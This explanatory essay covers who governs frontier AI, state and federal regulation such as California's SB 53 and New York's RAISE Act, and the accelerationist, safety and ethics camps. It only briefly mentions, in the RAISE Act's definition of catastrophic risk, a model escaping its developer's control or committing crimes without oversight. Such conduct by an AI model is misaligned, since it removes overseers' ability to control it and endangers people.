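# Who Governs Frontier AI: The Camps in the Debate and the Case for a Public Coalition

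## Who decides how frontier AI is built

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose system can write software, answer a medical question and draft a contract, while older AI programs each did a single job. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

Because frontier AI keeps advancing, lawmakers who want to regulate it need a fixed threshold, and most have chosen the amount of computing used in training. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and its regulators can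 also designate smaller models individually. Any such threshold is rough, because a developer that trains more efficiently could match its rivals' systems while staying below it.

Accounts of the politics of frontier AI usually describe a contest between three camps, each with shared core beliefs, its own institutions and a sense of belonging. Accelerationists think companies should develop AI faster and with few legal restraints. The safety-focused camp worries mainly about catastrophe from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. The ethics-focused camp worries mainly about harm AI already does, such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

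Some critics object that whichever camp prevails, the public has no part in the decision. David Leslie and colleagues made an early version of this complaint in *Frontier AI, power, and the public interest*, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2024. They asked who was actually in charge at the international AI summits of 2023, who set the agenda and who controlled the means of producing the technology. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* gives a reason to address these questions first. AI policies often commit to "the public interest", but the phrase has no agreed meaning, so a dispute about what it requires soon becomes a dispute about who gets to decide.

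A frontier AI system involves at least five decisions: whether to train it, how fast to proceed, when to release it, where to build the data centres it runs in, and who receives the gains. Different people make these decisions, and the law regulates some decisions much more than others.

### Whether to train, and how fast

No law in the United States requires a company to seek permission before training a frontier model. From January 2027, a large developer will have to file a disclosure statement before developing such a model in New York, but the items the act lists for the statement are names, addresses, owners and contact persons, not what the company plans to train. The decision therefore rests with company boards and whoever elects them.

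Two shares largely determine who controls Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) examines the company's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing. One share belongs to a holding company of the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide. The other belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees use it to elect a majority of the board. Members of the public can buy ordinary shares, but Anthropic warns in the filing that their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Judging by Lichtenberg's figures, the founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. Their control has limits. When most of them cannot agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's,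 and the share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three of the founders as members for 90 days.

Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and says that the trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits. As of October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Trustees like these may well stop managers who want to move recklessly, but they hold their seats because of their expertise, and voters cannot remove them.

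OpenAI gives the comparable power to a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under a reorganisation completed in October 2025, the foundation appoints the directors of the commercial company, in which Microsoft and other investors hold stakes. Meta has no equivalent body, and its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls more than half of the votes with less than 15% of the shares. Although the three companies differ a good deal in how far anyone could overrule the chief executive, what an outsider can do about a decision to train a model is nearly the same at each.

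The pace of development is harder for any one company to control. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing shows $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. A company with bills of that size needs the income that new models bring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is still the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down.

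The federal government has opposed a slowdown. Mackenzie Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) recounts how President Donald Trump threatened the frontier companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. The companies had been saying that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, was the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. A White House accord of 29 September 2026 then approved regular meetings between them on safety standards. The next morning, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, disclosed an investigation into several of the signatories. Austin concludes that the administration can now approve the coordination it likes and keep prosecution in reserve for a slowdown. Austin infers this from the order of events, though an official at the commission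 lent it some support by explaining that America needed to win the race "absolutely".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They are modeling it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that a federal agency oversees the stockbrokers' body, but nobody would oversee this one.

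### When to release

Governments have written more rules about release than about any other decision. In Washington, almost all of these rules are voluntary. Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by 4 November 2026, according to 張's (2026) Chinese-language news report, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. The White House considered compulsory checks in the spring, after Anthropic reported that its Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, this led to an executive order in June under which companies may voluntarily give the government access to a model before release. A federal testing centre has agreements for such access with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

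OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia made further promises in the September accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but leaves the companies to police themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation.

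The government can still restrict a release when the rules are voluntary. CSIS notes that on 12 June 2026 the government used an export control directive to cut off access to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, for everyone who was not a US citizen. This is the clearest case of the state overriding a frontier company, but officials acted without a vote in Congress, and the public had no more say than it had in the company's own decision.

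According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), three states have passed binding laws: California, New York and Illinois. All three laws are based on disclosure. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk and guard against it. They must report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The law also provides for CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes much of SB 53 as writing into law what the major companies already claimed to do. However, companies could previously abandon their safety frameworks at will, and the law now requires them to have one.

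New York's RAISE Act, which took a coalition of 55 organisations to pass, follows the same pattern with a tighter clock. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A large developer will have to:

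- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part;
- report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger;
- send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that it uses only internally.

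New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

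The version of New York's AI safety law that the legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. The final version has no such ban. A company must follow its own framework, but it writes that framework itself, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. An early draft also required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois's SB 315, which begins to apply in 2027, does require independent evaluation.

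The companies have not offered to fill the gap themselves. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not commit to holding back a model that failed an independent safety test.

The European Union goes furthest in regulating frontier AI. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents, and a code of practice explains how. CSIS finds that the EU rules cover more models and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any American state law. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. As a last resort, it can also order a model off the European market, a power that neither California nor New York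 gave its regulators.

*New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a November 2026 proposal in New York for audits by state-licensed auditors, closer scrutiny of how companies develop models and possibly limits on their computing power. Limits on computing power would extend regulation beyond the release of models to their training and the pace of development, which no American law now regulates. Federal pre-emption, in which a national rule overrides state laws on the same matter, could block this proposal and override the existing state acts.

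### Data centres and gains

Data centres need land, electricity and water, so local councils, state utility regulators and the neighbours who attend their hearings all have some power over them. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* treats local opposition as a contest over who will control AI, and notes that the industry's financiers have responded with more political spending. The federal government supports the builders. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that Trump backed more data centres on the day of the accord. A local refusal blocks a data centre at that site, but the developer can try the next county.

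The gains from frontier AI go first to the owners. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company has placed about 5% of its equity in a Public Benefit Fund. Because these large sums are gifts, the givers choose the terms. A legislature could claim a share for the public through taxes or ownership, but the RAISE Act charges developers only the cost of running the office that supervises them.

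### What the public can reach

Public influence here means the power of people outside companies and government to change a decision about AI. Answering a poll does not count, nor does taking part in a consultation that a company may ignore. The public has few formal channels for this influence. Citizens can elect the legislators who write laws like SB 53, but those laws mostly require disclosure around a release. Citizens can also speak at planning hearings or buy shares that carry almost no power.

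Under the RAISE Act, anyone may report a critical safety incident to the state, though the office has to review only the reports that developers send. Each developer must also give the public a way to contact it. From 2028 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents, without company names. The incident reports themselves are exempt from public records requests, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue. The public will therefore learn more than it does now, though usually late and in aggregate, and will still have no way to stop a training run or a release. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* calls for measures the act lacks, including public review of decisions about frontier models and a right for people to appeal automated decisions about them.

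### The argument in six steps

Different critics make different parts of the case for a public coalition, and their claims can be put in order as one argument. The first four steps could all be true and the conclusion still be wrong if a narrower alliance can win or a broad one drifts to other subjects.

1. **A few companies and officials decide.** Austin says this most bluntly: nobody elected OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to decide how much harm the world should accept in return for AI's benefits. For training, pace and release the evidence above largely bears the claim out, while data centres are a partial exception. One can reply that voters did elect Trump and the state legislatures. That reply works for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It does little for a threat on social media or an accord that no legislature voted on.

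2. **No existing camp gives the public a share in the decision.** A camp may want very different outcomes from its rivals and still leave the choice to experts, founders or markets. Even some critics of concentrated power stop short of the general public. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, rejects a frontier that exists only inside a handful of private companies, and his remedy is a research commons for the best minds across institutions.

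3. **Most people want something that camps and parties could jointly support.** Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans favoured independent safety standards even at the price of slower development. The step needs more than agreement in a survey, however. It needs a demand definite enough to write into law, on which people still agree once they hear the details.

4. **An unorganised majority loses to organised money.** Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, tells the story of Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in 2026 and lost. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that may spend without limit if it does not coordinate with candidates), spent more than $7.6 million against him. Its funders include OpenAI's president. The case is less tidy than it sounds, because a group with $20 million from Anthropic spent on Bores's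 side.

5. **Only a coalition across camps and parties is large enough to win.** Such a cross-cutting coalition would unite people around shared demands and let them keep their other disagreements. Bores has since founded a non-profit, Who Decides, to help advocacy groups agree on what he calls "a shared floor of an agenda", though by mid-September every politician who had contacted him was Democrat. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action*, from the ethics-focused camp, urges AI advocates to join wider movements against the power of the technology industry. The hard word in this step is "only", since the state laws show that narrower efforts can win something.

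6. **Such a coalition would keep frontier AI among its aims.** People who join over electricity bills or jobs may have little interest in how a company tests its next model. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, welcome the opposition to data centres, which crosses party lines, and worry that it draws attention away from the power of the AI companies themselves.

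## How the camps are defined, and whether they exist

Critics who say that no existing camp gives the public a share in decisions about frontier AI assume that the camps exist and that an outsider can tell who belongs to which. Since 2023, writers have divided the debate into as few as two groups and as many as six. The number varies mainly because some writers sort people by their beliefs about AI, and others by their choice of words, funding or social ties.

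### What each map sorts by

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), Schneier and Sanders first distinguished the factions by their language. "Doomsayers", who fear human extinction, speak of safety. "Reformers" speak of ethics or integrity and want action on harms AI already causes. "Warriors" speak of national security and competition with China. Schneier and Sanders then looked for the interests behind this language. They discussed OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among the warriors, and argued that the regulations both men favoured would burden smaller competitors. They also said they shared the reformers' concerns, so they were partly arguing for one of the groups they described.

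Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, sorts the camps by belief. *AI Triad*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a November 2025 discussion at Harvard, lists three: accelerationists, "safetyists" and "skeptics". The skeptics reject stories of both salvation and doom. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) adds a policy programme for each camp: voluntary industry standards, licences for frontier models, and consumer protection with antitrust law. Sorting by belief works well for a manifesto but less well for a person, who may share beliefs with two of the camps.

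For Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, social ties matter as much as belief. Justen wrote the guide for journalists new to the subject, and discloses working for an organisation that a major funder of AI safety supports. A "tribe" in this guide is a collection of people who:

- see AI as something larger than a new product or their day job;
- share core beliefs and assumptions about AI and ways of framing it;
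- feel camaraderie with others who share those beliefs;
- share some community infrastructure, such as annual events, funders or online forums.

These conditions exclude some groups that might seem like camps. "China hawks" don't qualify because nearly everyone in Washington wants to beat China, and rival camps use that aim to justify opposite policies. University computer scientists don't qualify either, because they share a profession but, in Justen's view, no passionate ideology about AI's future.

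*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists six groups and tracks their money and political positions. Gage runs the Higher Ground Institute, which updated the guide three days after the November 2026 midterm elections. A public tracker of campaign money uses only two labels, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", and Gage objects that these hide which groups are involved. The $44.4 million spent on the "pro-safety" side came from two different groups. The safety-focused camp, with Anthropic as a large funder, backed friendly candidates in both parties. The AI populists, who object more to a wealthy few controlling AI than to the technology itself, tried to make the industry's money a liability for the candidates it helped.

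In an earlier version of the guide, Gage said that the AI populists start from the question "who has power?" and every other group from "what is AI?". Because the map mixes two questions, a person can belong in two places. Someone may expect a catastrophe from AI and also think that too few people control it. Super PAC spending can't settle such cases, because three of the six groups had no super PACs in the election. Vocabulary has also become a poor guide. According to Gage, "safety" means preventing extinction to one group, preventing discrimination to another and protecting children to a third, while the industry's allies hear it as a cover for rules that favour established companies.

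Most of the groups correspond roughly to the accelerationist, safety-focused and ethics-focused camps:

| Map | Accelerationist | Safety-focused | Ethics-focused | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders | No separate group | Doomsayers | Reformers | Warriors |
| Zittrain | Accelerationists | Safetyists | Skeptics | None |
| Justen | Tech Right | AI safety | Ethics & Bias, or "Bluesky AI" | MAGA base |
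| Gage | Tech Right | AI Safety | AI Ethics | AI Populists, MAGA Populists, Pragmatists |

The last column has grown because the debate has spread beyond the technology industry. In March 2023, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) described a quarrel among technologists. By September 2026, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) was introducing American radio listeners to a range of competing ideologies. Its illustration showed Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the White House adviser David Sacks alongside AI researchers and Anthropic's chief executive.

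### Two camps against one

People who prefer to divide the debate into three camps often add that two of them side against the third on almost every issue. Each of the three possible pairings has occurred. The alliances change from issue to issue, which would explain why newcomers who expect two sides find the debate so hard to follow.

In 2025, the safety-focused and ethics-focused camps both opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the accelerationists supported. The Senate struck the ban from a larger bill. Tran sees a similar alliance behind California's SB 53, which included whistleblower protections that both camps had wanted.

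The ethics-focused camp and the accelerationists both opposed the safety-focused camp in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a safety non-profit, had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and other groups had published warnings. According to Justen, the ethics-focused camp responded by asking why speculative dangers were getting all the attention, while accelerationists dismissed the dangers as fantasy. At a public debate in Toronto that June, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist sceptical of the industry's claims, argued on the same side. Both denied that AI research posed an existential threat, meaning a threat of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. LeCun expected engineers to solve the problems that arose. Mitchell doubted that AI would be capable of such harm any time soon, and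 thought job losses and disinformation were more pressing.

Accelerationists and the safety-focused camp tend to agree that AI may soon surpass people at most tasks, a claim many in the ethics-focused camp regard as hype. An article in Prospect links both camps to the same family of ideas about humanity's distant future, for which the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL.

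Whenever three groups split over a yes-or-no question, two of them must end up on the same side, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. It does show that no two camps are permanent allies, because every pairing occurs. The pairings also differ in what they can achieve. Opposition to the ban on state laws united people behind a vote in Congress. LeCun and Mitchell reached the same conclusion but had no shared programme, and accelerationists and the safety-focused camp draw opposite policies from their shared belief that AI will be very powerful.

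Some alliances also include people outside the three camps. Justen reports that safety advocates and traditional national security hawks both want strict controls on exporting advanced chips to China, while the Tech Right would rather sell them. Bannon and several Republican politicians, who don't clearly belong to any of the three camps, joined left-wing senators in fighting the ban on state laws.

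### Hard cases

Anthropic falls in the safety-focused camp whether one sorts by belief, social ties or money. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed a 2023 statement that called preventing extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Justen, seven senior staff who left OpenAI, reportedly over safety, founded the company, and its early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind the largest safety funder in the guide. Gage reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had given $40 million to the non-profit that leads the camp's election network.

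The safety-focused camp is itself divided over Anthropic. People close to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to spread the fear of extinction by AI, tend to see the company as hypocritical for building the technology it warns about. Others see it as a cautious developer that can set an example and warn others of the danger. Support for the 2023 statement does not separate companies from their critics, since Altman and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed it too. For the question of who governs frontier AI, the most important fact about Anthropic is that it is one of the few companies making the decisions, which none of these groupings captures.

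Bannon is hard to classify for different reasons. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes populist conservatives who worry about displaced workers, vast power in the hands of an unaccountable elite, and AI's effects on families and local communities. The ethics-focused camp shares the worries about workers and power, but its members come largely from the political left. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Senator Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". Justen and Gage add a group for Trump's populist supporters to account for Bannon. This is sensible, but it mixes a group that already existed for other reasons with groups that formed around AI.

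Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton hold that AI is a "normal technology", as transformative as electricity or the internet but no more of a break with the past. Tran classes them as skeptics because of their beliefs. Justen says they have no "tribe", because nobody is holding conferences, lobbying politicians or spending millions to promote their thesis. Both classifications are correct by their own criteria. The choice of criterion matters for a public coalition because a map of organisations will leave out any opinion that has no organisation behind it, even a common one.

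If the camps are defined by how fast people want AI to develop, Yudkowsky has moved from one extreme to the other. As a teenager in the 1990s he joined the Extropians, an email list of technological optimists. In about 1998 he wrote that the "Interim Meaning of Life" was to reach the "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence outstrips ours, "as fast as possible". In 2023 he wrote in *Time* magazine that "we need to shut it all down". Yet he still believed that AI would transform everything, and he kept much of his social world, since LessWrong, the forum he later founded, grew partly out of the Extropians. This history supports the idea that accelerationists and the safety-focused camp have common roots. It also shows that people can change their minds about policy without leaving the community they argue with.

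### What researchers have measured

The maps are based mostly on their makers' knowledge of the debate. A few researchers have looked for more systematic evidence, and three studies directly address whether the camps are real.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a second check by a language model, they narrowed these down to 6,442 relevant papers by 20,690 authors. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the 9.5% that matched both as mixed. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written together.

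In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If two groups of similar size mixed at random, about 50% would. Researchers were also harder to reach across the divide. Five steps from co-author to co-author connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random.

They add that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields. This finding is weaker, because the share was still 52.9% with random labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of co-author networks, in which a few people are connected to many others.

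The 83.1% is also partly a result of how the study labels authors. An author's label comes from the same papers that link the author to colleagues. Two people who write a paper together both take on its keywords, which makes their labels more alike, and shuffling the labels does not correct for this. By the study's definitions, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author could never have shared a paper, since the paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Among authors with two or more papers, 51% were mixed, although a single stray keyword was enough to qualify. The study is good evidence that researchers cluster, but much weaker evidence that they form two closed communities. It also leaves out the preprints and online forums where much safety research first appears.

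*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) takes the division between AI ethics and AI safety as given and compares what the two fields study. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified the risks and remedies in each paper by hand, using titles and abstracts.

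Some subjects belonged almost entirely to one field. Racial disparities and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions appeared in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and self-improving systems appeared in the safety papers. But both fields worked on faulty benchmarks, misuse, weak governance, explaining how models reach their outputs, and teaching AI systems human values.

The ethics and safety papers covered overlapping subjects but rarely engaged with each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They put 95.4% of the papers under "disengagement". Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Only 32 papers, fewer than 1%, rejected the other field's framing outright, and 26 of those were ethics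 papers. Another 59 tried to build something that served both fields.

"Disengagement" sounds worse than what the study measured. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they scored papers as disengaged for saying little about the other field. An author working on a narrow technical problem may have had no reason to say more. The scores are also somewhat unreliable. Agreement between the researchers' scores and the model's was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgements.

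The need for public oversight with real authority came up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that tried to bridge the fields, but in only 1 of the 21 ethics papers that did. It also came up in 7 of the 26 ethics papers that attacked the safety field. The numbers are small, but they don't support the idea that only one field cares about public control.

Only *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) included the accelerationists. It examined one text for each camp: a problem statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded; *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. It compared the future hoped for or feared in each text, the picture of the social order, the role given to science and technology, and the room left for human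 choice.

The three texts differ most over who should act. MIRI looks to governments and a global agreement, Andreessen to entrepreneurs and markets, and DAIR to the communities that technology affects. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find that each text treats the future as settled unless people adopt its remedy. They call all three deterministic, which seems harsh on DAIR. DAIR's warning that AI will deepen inequality unless people resist gives them a reason to act, and DAIR expressly says that people can refuse to build a harmful system.

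Close reading of this kind can reveal assumptions that a keyword count would miss. It cannot show that there are three camps, because Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the camps before the texts. It also cannot show how many people in a camp agree with its manifesto. Manifestos exist to draw sharp distinctions, so comparing three of them will tend to make the camps look further apart than their members are.

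### The case that the split is a stereotype

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the familiar picture of ethics against safety is a caricature. In this picture, the ethics side cares about present injustice, sees social causes and distrusts the hype, while the safety side cares about extinction, sees a technical problem and believes the hype. The paper accepts that there are real differences between the two communities. They grew out of different academic disciplines, and they disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, which leads to many of their other disputes. They also tend to weigh interests differently, with the safety community trying to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, and the ethics community giving priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

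They object that these differences do not divide people into two groups. They list many other questions on which people disagree, such as whether intelligence is measurable, whether openly released models are dangerous and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic. Answers to these questions may be somewhat correlated, but many people hold combinations that fit neither side. Both the political left and the right include people who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it. The two communities also have much in common, including distrust of technology companies' promises and support for many of the same regulations.

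Bristow and colleagues argue from examples and published statements, without counting how many people hold each view. Examples are enough to refute the claim that everyone belongs to one of two camps, but they can't show how many people do, and the caricature might still describe most of the loudest participants. The paper also withholds some of its references and the names of everyone who commented on drafts because Bristow and colleagues considered the subject too sensitive, which hints that the division has real social force.

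The argument and the measurements conflict less than their titles suggest. In the published version, Bristow and colleagues describe "two overlapping communities", and Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. On this evidence, the safety-focused and ethics-focused camps exist as networks of people who mostly work within their own camp, but their opinions overlap and vary considerably within each camp. There is no comparable study of the accelerationists. The evidence that they form a camp consists of descriptions like Justen's and campaign records, which show that a handful of investors and executives supply most of the money.

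All of these findings concern researchers, writers and donors. They provide little evidence about voters, who may hold opinions on AI without having heard of any camp.

### Whether the labels widen the gap

Bristow and colleagues warn that the two-camp picture could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. They draw on political scientists' idea of ideological sorting, in which people's opinions line up into mutually exclusive groups. Someone who hears that there are two sides picks one, adopts its other opinions and stops listening to the other side. This leaves fewer people who hold views from both sides and can explain each to the other. Politicians may then attach the sides to parties, as happened with climate change and the Covid pandemic.

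The account is plausible, and some details support it. Roytburg and Miller point out that a conference series meant to unite safety and ethics research still tends to put the two in separate tracks in its calls for papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that a lack of dialogue between the fields lets caricatures persist, such as the belief that all safety researchers prioritize the far future over the present. Justen chose the word "tribe" because it is unflattering, and ends the guide by asking readers not to join one. But none of these writers tested whether a label changes what people think or whom they work with. A proper test would follow the same researchers from before the labels spread until afterwards.

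The division between the two camps is older than the labels, though the labels may have hardened it. Justen traces the safety-focused camp to the Extropians of the 1990s, and the ethics-focused camp to research in the mid-2010s on bias in facial recognition and criminal sentencing. The two had different founders, funders and meeting places well before the open letters of 2023 made their dispute widely known.

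The camp names are also useful. Tran needs the names "safetyist" and "skeptic" to propose that the two groups work together. Bristow and colleagues themselves recommend "surprising validators", people who publicly say that the other side is right about something, and such agreement is surprising only if the sides have names.

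## Accelerationists

Accelerationists are the newest of the three camps and the most powerful in Washington. Their ideas reached the White House less than three years after appearing in a pseudonymous newsletter, but without most of the original philosophy.

### From physics to the White House

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as an attempt to derive a political outlook from physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the pseudonymous Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue that matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. In their account, living things do this by copying themselves, and intelligence helps them find more energy to use. Companies and states are larger organisms made up of many people, and capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whoever uses them best. They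 conclude that people should speed this process up and follow the "will of the universe".

In the notes, Jezos and bayeslord also argue that heavy regulation slows progress because it makes companies and technologies more alike. They base this on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to how much its members differ in fitness.

The physics supports much less than this. Thermodynamics can show which way a process tends to run, but not how fast it will run or whether anyone should want it to. To illustrate the last point, a commenter under the notes imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe has a use for her nutrients. The appeal to Fisher has a weakness that matters more for AI. Variety helps a population only if the failures don't destroy everyone else too, and accelerationists and the safety-focused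 camp disagree about whether AI failures would be contained in this way.

Marc Andreessen kept the conclusions but dropped most of the physics. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) puts Jezos and bayeslord at the top of a list of "patron saints" and describes markets as a "discovery machine" that no central planner can match. But Andreessen changed the goal to a population of at least 50 billion human beings, and he insists that technology serves them. Jezos expects intelligence to leave biology behind as it spreads to the stars, and the notes profess no particular allegiance to biological life.

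Fewer people have called themselves e/acc since 2024, according to Justen, but the outlook survived in the Tech Right, the investors and executives who moved towards Trump. In July 2024, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz said they supported Trump because of their agenda for "little tech", their name for start-ups, according to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026). David Sacks, an investor and co-host of the podcast "All-In", was AI czar for Trump's first year back in office. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks now co-chairs the president's science council, where Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also sit.

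Sacks was one of three officials who signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan was published on 23 July, and its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and tells agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI. It also tells them to consider a state's AI laws when they award AI funding, though it says Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. These instructions rest on claims about markets, government and China, not on thermodynamics, and someone could accept those claims without having heard of e/acc.

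### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto six weeks later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agrees that technology has done immense good and that delaying it does great harm, but disagrees that progress will go in the right direction by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty, and solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate research and public funding. He doubts that "maximize profit" would have produced either result.

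Buterin calls his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential", meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. He would speed up those that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure operating systems. His reason is partly political: people who can protect themselves easily have less need of a powerful authority to protect them. He suggests that Switzerland's mountains helped it keep a government in which the cantons hold much of the power and referendums settle major questions.

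Buterin shares the investors' fear of centralised control but extends it to companies. He warns that the management tools that let OpenAI serve more than 100 million customers with 500 employees could let "a 5-person board" keep firm control of a country. He also ran online polls asking whether one body should monopolise a technology too dangerous for general use or everyone should wait ten years for it. On three platforms, and for each of three possible monopolists, respondents overwhelmingly chose to wait. Buterin had not expected this result, though it is weak evidence of public opinion because the respondents were whoever happened to see his posts.

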